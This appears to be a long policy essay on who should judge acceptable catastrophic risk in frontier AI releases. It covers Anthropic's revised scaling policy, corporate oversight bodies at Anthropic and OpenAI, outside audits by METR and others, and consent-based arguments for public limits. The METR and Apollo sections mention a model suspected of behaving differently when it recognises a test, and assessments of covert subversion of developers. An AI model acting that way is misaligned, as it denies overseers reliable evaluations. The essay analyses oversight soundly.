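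The fourth premise depends on quantities that Anthropic's policy does not estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's models carry a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and those of its two rivals carry 1.5% each. These risks are small enough to add, so the total is about 3.5%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to about 3% if the rivals' risk stays the same, and it exceeds 3.5% only if their combined risk rises by more than a sixth. That could happen if the rivals hired the careful developer's safety researchers and put them to other work, or if its research had been making everyone's models safer.

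If the careful developer has a new model that it cannot protect properly, and its own risk rises to 1.5%, a pause would remove three times as much risk. The pause would then do harm only if the rivals' risk rose by more than half. This is a problem for the argument, because the old pledge applied only when Anthropic could not make its own model acceptably safe, which is when a pause removes the most risk.

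A conflict of interest threatens the fifth premise most directly. A developer that overestimates how careful it is will find the argument convincing when it shouldn't, and the conclusion also protects its revenue.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
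- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments use Anthropic's demanding definition of "highly capable", which depends on automating AI research. They also leave out the case that seems most likely in a close race, where Anthropic has several rivals and at least one is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply in a close race, and one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough, and admits that it will often have too little information to tell.

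In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It described this revision as mostly a clarification. Because the wording states an intention, outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had not kept to it.

Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the old pledge was never unconditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts from a lower level that it will raise if rivals do more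 or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft of a model by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry, though Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's other reason for the change is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. As in the worked example, a strict criterion gave the firm a reason to bias its estimate. The new policy lets Anthropic report a high risk and release the model anyway. That may produce more candid estimates, but the criterion constrains the company less.

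Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They largely accept the collective action argument and would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt the public would react the same way to a report admitting a high risk. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level.

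Critics can reply that every developer can use the same argument. If five developers each believe they are the careful one, each points to the other four and carries on, which gives the others more evidence for the second premise. Williams and Freund worry about a version of this, in which other companies use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

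A defender can answer that the argument may still be sound for each developer, since no single company can end the race by leaving it. This is a fair defense of refusing to pause unilaterally, but it does not explain why the developer should decide whether the risk is acceptable. If a single authority could stop all five developers at once, the second premise would be false and the argument would fail. Anthropic prefers third-party governance of all the leading developers, and Williams and Freund argue that by its own logic the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

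### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

If the developer decides, much depends on who inside the company can refuse a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated mission and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that this legal form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The company created the Trust to fill that gap.

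The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The founders helped select the first group. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A ban on shares doesn't remove every kind of gain. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want to join the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's judgement. By late October the other four trustees were the head of a health charity, the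 head of a security think tank, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. They probably rely heavily on the company's briefings, or on the outside reviews they can request, for details of the risks.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to work through the board. It can also lose its majority there when a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, one of the four seats was empty, so the Trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three. The chief executive breaks ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

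Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders now control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. They also have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held about 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times reports that the leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces what they would keep, but a higher share price still means more money for the causes they care about.

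It is less clear whether the Trust can stop a release when marginal risk plays no major part in the decision, because the trustees then see the Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a wider power to block important decisions, under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on matters such as releasing a dangerous model. There appears to be no public case of the Trust rejecting a Risk Report, removing a director or stopping a release.

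### The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee

OpenAI's equivalent has a clearer veto. In October 2025, the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for commitments from OpenAI.

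Two of the commitments directly concern residual risk. The directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, including halting a release. According to Stokel-Walker, it can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the committee can apply a stricter standard than the executives do.

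Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, finds this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted. The delays show that the committee has some influence, but not whether it would keep opposing a launch worth billions.

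The committee is only partly independent. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The commitments required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only the Foundation. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named one. That same month the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who attends meetings of the business's board without a vote. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees, through a stake worth close to $200bn. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

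The committee also has practical limits. Its members are part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the business. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the security failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

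Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, partly because of that attack. The attack is limited evidence of a breach, because directors who considered only the mission could still oversee a company that made a technical mistake. Showing a breach would require knowing what the directors considered.

The commitments do have one advantage over Anthropic's dropped pledge. OpenAI made them to public officials, whom its leaders must meet regularly, so it cannot simply remove them in the next version of a company policy. To that extent, the committee is an internal check with some outside support.

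OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have a legal power that is hard to use in practice. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Within four days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so the episode didn't test whether the board could block a release on safety grounds. But a future board that wants to stop a lucrative release would have to expect similar pressure.

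### Officers, audits and reports from staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, reviews major contracts, and decides how the Responsible Scaling Policy applies in doubtful cases. But the policy does not bar the officer from owning shares, and it does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a release. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer's role in release decisions is only advisory.

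Anthropic reviews its own implementation of the policy, in addition to the yearly outside check on its procedures. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general require an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. An audit can establish that a required test never took place, but if it covers only procedure, it will pass a company that ran every test and interpreted all the results too favorably.

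Staff may notice problems that an audit misses. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board receives an update on reports every quarter and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. These precautions are sensible, but the channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself allows too much risk has no breach to report. Anthropic's ban on gagging clauses does leave that person free to object in public.

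### Which fault each check could cure

Campos and colleagues propose to divide these roles more sharply, as other industries do. A risk owner is responsible for managing a particular risk. Other people challenge the owner's decisions, the board oversees them, and auditors independent of the owner check whether the whole system works. This division is meant to keep anyone from checking their own work. Anthropic's officer partly combines the first two roles, by approving decisions and overseeing whether the company follows its policy. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk also holds several roles at once.

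The worked example had two faults: a biased estimate and costs that fall on others. The table matches each check to the fault it could plausibly reduce.

| Check | Who appoints it | Financial stake | What it can block | Known use | Fault it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-Term Benefit Trust** | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | None allowed | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; wider powers undisclosed | Elects directors; no known veto | Costs borne by others; also biased estimates when it requests an outside review |
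| **OpenAI's safety committee** | Drawn from the Foundation's board | Foundation owns 26%; some directors have business ties | Any release | Two formal requests for delay | Costs borne by others |
| **Responsible Scaling Officer** | Anthropic | Not barred | Releases, jointly with the chief executive | None known | Biased estimates |
| **Internal review and audit** | The company | Not barred for staff | Nothing | None known | Biased estimates, if it examines conclusions |
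| **Reports from staff** | Staff come forward themselves | Not barred | Nothing | None known | Biased estimates |

Separating roles inside a company mostly improves its estimate of the risk, which the owners have their own reasons to want. But an auditor who works for the company checks decisions against the company's own criterion for acceptable risk and does not make that criterion stricter.

The Trust and OpenAI's committee could set a stricter criterion for acceptable risk, because their members are supposed to count losses that the owners would ignore. But they would also need a risk estimate they could rely on, and for now nearly all their information comes from the companies they are meant to restrain.

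## The view that outside assessors should check the developer's judgement

If trustees and committee members depend on the developer for their information, one remedy is to show the evidence to outside assessors, who test the developer's claims and publish what they find. On this view, the developer still decides whether to release a model. It could ignore a critical assessor, though it would have to do so in public.

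Outsiders have tested models for years, and the assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research* go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such work helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots, which are the usual reasons given for it. In 2026, assessors increasingly examined the developer's reasoning as well as its models, and some began to work inside the companies.

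### The case for auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They doubt that developers could fix this just by publishing more, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. In other industries, an auditor sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

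The proposal is for AI auditors to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditors would be private organisations, some of them run for profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. A small group of experts could see the developer's secrets under a strict confidentiality agreement, so the proposal keeps some of the advantages that defenders of internal checks say the developer has.

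An audit of this kind would cover the whole company, because a model might pass every test and still do harm if the developer guarded it badly against theft or let its own staff use it without monitoring. Under the proposal, each conclusion would also carry conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a developer may change its model or safeguards within days of the audit.

Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

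- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor can say something about risks across the company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would let the auditor take still fewer assumptions for granted while examining the full range of systems, processes and risks. Auditors can't yet do this.
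- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

At the two levels now within reach, an auditor cannot rule out that the developer has misled it. That is a serious limitation when the concern is a conflict of interest. A developer can mislead an auditor without lying, by handing over only the analyses it finds convincing.

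Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their argument may still be right, but assessors also have an interest in the outcome, since these organisations would presumably get more work or influence if audits became normal.

### Five questions about independence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. They would make auditors disclose financial relationships, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. Most of what matters about a particular assessor's independence comes down to five questions:

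- **Who pays?** An assessor that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be gentle.
- **Who picks the assessor?** A developer can choose a sympathetic one without ever putting pressure on it.
- **Who sets the scope?** An honest answer to a harmless question is still harmless.
- **What access does the assessor get?** It may be able to question what it sees but have no way of knowing what it missed.
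- **Who controls publication?** A finding that stays private gives the board better information, perhaps, but the public learns nothing.

An outside assessor's strength in one area, such as independent funding, can't make up for a weakness in another, such as access to evidence. An assessor funded generously by a charity for years would still fail if the developer let it read only a summary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

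METR publishes many of the terms of its reviews along with the findings, so the reviews are useful for trying out the five questions. It first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, as a pilot. According to METR, Anthropic provided unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model behaved differently when it could recognise a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

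The next review found a larger gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a 40% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

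Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises how Anthropic ran the survey. Anthropic told respondents that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and labelled the key table as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up selectively with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Honest people could produce a biased estimate in roughly this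 way, because each choice is small and has an innocent explanation, but all of them push the estimate down, which suits a company that profits from releasing the model.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Nobody could have had the evidence from public use before the release. METR published the review on 8 May, far too late to inform the decision to launch.

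METR does well on payment because it accepts no compensation for assessing risk, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for model use. METR raised commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to buy tokens. But it can't buy access to unreleased models and internal documents, which only the developer can provide, so an assessor that refuses money can still worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

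Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. The May review covered one section of one report, and not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where METR lacks expertise. METR chose which claims to grade within the section it reviewed. It had access to a non-public supplement, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions from its previous review. Anthropic itself told METR that one person hadn't answered the survey question. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that the outside check depended on the company's candour.

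The arrangement was weakest at publication, because Anthropic could redact sensitive material or veto the whole review. It used neither power. The veto was less dangerous because METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften the wording without being asked. METR says it wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

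OpenAI had similar control in June 2026, when METR tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about the results. Lawyers might check a post for trade secrets, but a communications team normally looks after the company's image.

### The pledges of September 2026

An assessor who receives a file can only question what is in it, whereas one embedded at the developer can, in principle, read the internal discussion that led to a test or ask a junior engineer why the team abandoned another one. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Anthropic committed to embedded assessors. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI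 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he promised "employee-like access" to internal systems.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge, because an independent assessment can last just a week and give the assessors no access to anything an employee would see.

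OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers between the pledge and mid-November. According to the blogger thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI's reason, in thezvi's paraphrase, was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. The researchers say they fear the company is retreating from Altman's promise. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing assessors negotiate for small improvements in access that week and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already offered much more.

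Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule at a company that was also narrowing its pledge. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three shared and what they were allowed to share. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals make embedding assessors harder, because it depends on employees talking to them and other employees now have a reason to say less when they are unsure of the rules.

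### What Anthropic did next

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings might leak trade secrets. METR responded on 14 October with a public proposal that asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that, in a proposal for alignment assessments, which examine whether models act as their developers intend, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

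Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

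METR is so far the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. For now, the outside experts on biological weapons have weaker rights than METR, although such weapons are one of the dangers the thresholds exist to address.

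UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle just to read what an AI developer produces. METR's own experience partly supports his objection. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. The banking comparison also fails in a more basic way, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

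A METR report of 5 November showed how much redactions can matter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had let METR spend 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project was separate from the embedding pledge and began before it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

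Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

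Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell which explains any particular cut. The report's publication also doesn't prove that Anthropic would allow a damaging finding to be published. It came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster progress may alarm safety researchers but attract investors. A harder test would be whether Anthropic allowed publication of a finding it had a commercial reason to hide.

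### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

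The table compares the four agreements, with Anthropic's arrangement with METR in the last row.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who picks | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at OpenAI** | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | OpenAI | One training run; METR sets its own priorities within it | Versions of the model saved during training, training and test records, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
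| **Apollo Research** | Unclear | OpenAI, which also selects the staff Apollo may interview | Four agreed claims about subversion | Six people for four months; selected models, data and code | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Transluce** | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety case documents and researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
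| **Goodfire** | Unclear | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| **METR at Anthropic** | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access close to that of the company's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |

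Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

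The rule on attestation has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to defend, because the person with the most important thing to say might never say it if the company knew.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will help OpenAI improve its training, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is badly placed to give an independent opinion on models it helps to build.

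Critics immediately complained that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi pointed out that no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would seem to be a central task for assessors with inside access.

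OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access that includes information on how test results affect release decisions.

The reply fairly explains why the four agreements differ, and narrow projects have advantages. Apollo, for example, has four definite claims to examine, so readers will be able to see whether it answered them. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why the agreements differ from what Altman said, since he had set a standard himself. OpenAI could also have worked from the broader terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

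### Paying assessors without making them dependent

METR takes no payment from the developers whose systems it assesses. This works for a few organisations with generous donors, but donors can lose interest, and they have their own views about AI. Brundage and colleagues want many more auditors, including commercial ones, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of the audits.

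A pooled levy would break the link between one developer's money and one assessor's income. Each developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and a separate body would hire the assessors. No developer could then punish an assessor for a harsh report by cancelling a contract. But only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, so the largest might supply much of the budget. If the pool were voluntary, an offended member could leave. All the developers would also have an interest in a small fund and undemanding assessments.

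Public funding avoids that common interest, but governments have interests of their own. A government may want a model released because its agencies use it, or because it fears falling behind another country. It can also cut the assessors' budget. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which makes generous public funding unlikely for now.

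Random assignment addresses a different problem, which is that developers can choose their own assessors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five organisations are qualified and one is known to be lenient. If developers choose, the lenient one could get all the work, giving the other four a reason to become lenient too. If a lottery decides, each gets about a fifth of the work, and being lenient doesn't bring in more. A lottery needs a reasonable number of qualified assessors in each speciality, since a team that understands biological weapons can't simply take over an analysis of a model's internals. At present there may be too few.

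Combining a levy with a lottery seems best in principle, because the developer neither pays the assessor directly nor chooses it. Researchers have tested how much payment affects an auditor's findings, in experiments discussed later. But even under this combination, the developer controls access. Unless a law requires audits, it can refuse access entirely or limit it, for example by letting the assessor see only three models and talk to nobody.

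### When the assessor and the developer disagree

Even if all five questions had good answers, outside assessment could leave part of the problem unsolved. In the worked example, an unbiased estimate closed only part of the gap between the risk the firm accepted and the risk society should accept. The rest came from the firm's criterion for acceptable risk, which an assessor does not change by checking the developer's claims against the developer's own rules.

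METR's November report illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research that depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi; RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR's Ajeya Cotra says that, from her reading of the policy and the report, Anthropic has already crossed it. Her reading is open to dispute because METR's central estimate is close to the threshold and its range extends well to either side. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands. If METR disagrees with that analysis, it can explain why in public but can do nothing more.

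Publishing its findings gives an assessor some influence over what a developer stands to lose. After a bad review, customers may hesitate, insurers may charge more, and legislators may take an interest. If the finding survives redaction and appears early enough, this could lower the highest level of risk at which release is profitable. But release can still be profitable for the developer when it leaves everyone else worse off, so the developer could accept the assessor's estimate in full and release the system anyway.

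## The view that a public authority should set the limit

An outside assessor can improve the estimate of the residual risk, but the developer still chooses how much risk to accept. On a third view, a public authority should set the limit, and developers should not be allowed to release a system whose residual risk exceeds it.

People usually defend this view with two arguments. The first is that a company with billions at stake will judge the risk badly. The second is that even an unbiased company has no right to accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. If bias were the only problem, any competent body with no stake in the release could set the limit, including a charity or a panel of academics. The second argument rules out the charity as well as the company, because neither answers to the people at risk. The first argument is empirical, so evidence that money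 does little to distort safety judgements would weaken it but not the second.

Suppose the firm in the worked example now estimates the risk perfectly and counts everyone's gains and losses equally with its own. It will release at any risk below society's break-even point of 0.5%. At a true risk of 0.45%, the firm goes ahead because society gains $5bn on average. But the firm itself gains $7.75bn and everyone else loses $2.75bn. (Everyone else receives $40bn in benefits and stands to lose $9.5tn, so they break even at about 0.42%.) The release therefore leaves outsiders worse off on average even though the firm has misjudged nothing. Someone could still defend it, since society as a whole gains on average and the firm could compensate the others out of its profit. The argument about standing is that the firm is not entitled to settle the matter by itself.

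### The argument from consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to work out when one person may put another at risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) writes that professional risk analysts accept a risk when the total benefits outweigh the total harm, weighted by its probability, regardless of who benefits and who is harmed. He wants analysts to justify exposing a particular person to the risk, which is harder than justifying the risk in general.

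His account can support a public limit on AI risk in five steps:

1. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless something outweighs that right.
2. Releasing a highly capable AI system puts people at risk of catastrophe, and most of them have not agreed to it.
3. Others may override the right only if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk.
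4. Reasonable people disagree about what is fair and beneficial, so the people at risk should have a say, through a body that answers to them.
5. A company does not answer to them, however good its judgement.

The argument takes both the right and the condition for overriding it from Hansson. He does not say who should decide whether the condition is met, so the argument also needs the two premises about accountability.

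A right not to be put at risk by others cannot be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He pointed out that people who believe in rights traditionally count even the theft of a penny as a violation. Since they recognise no minimum size of harm, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability, such as one in a million. Hansson concludes that any such limit has to come from outside the theory of rights. This supports the case for a public authority, because someone has to choose the limit if moral theory cannot provide it.

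Philosophers are still working on the puzzle. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes risk as probability from risk as a matter of what would normally happen. If risk is understood in the second way, a careful driver might impose very little of it, since she would hit someone only if something abnormal happened. A developer that knew determined users could get past its filter might not have that excuse, even if a catastrophe remained improbable.

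The argument also cannot require everyone's actual consent. If each resident could veto each driver, and each driver could veto the residents' coal fires, the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". With AI, one person could veto a release, and a patient waiting for a new medicine could veto the delay. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people with different attitudes to risk would not agree on a rule.

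### Driving and the factory beside the town

Hansson reaches his condition by testing five rules, each meant to fix a problem in the previous one. The table shows how they apply to driving and to a factory whose fumes slightly endanger the neighbouring town.

| Others may put a person at risk if ... | Driving | Factory beside a town |
|---|---|---|
| the total benefits are greater than the risk | Allowed | Allowed, even if the neighbours gain nothing |
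| she gains more than she risks | Forbidden, because a stranger's trip is no use to her | Forbidden unless she gains from the factory |
| she gains more than she risks, or many people share the same risk and she benefits from the arrangement | Allowed, because she may drive too | Usually forbidden, because distant customers do not share the risk |
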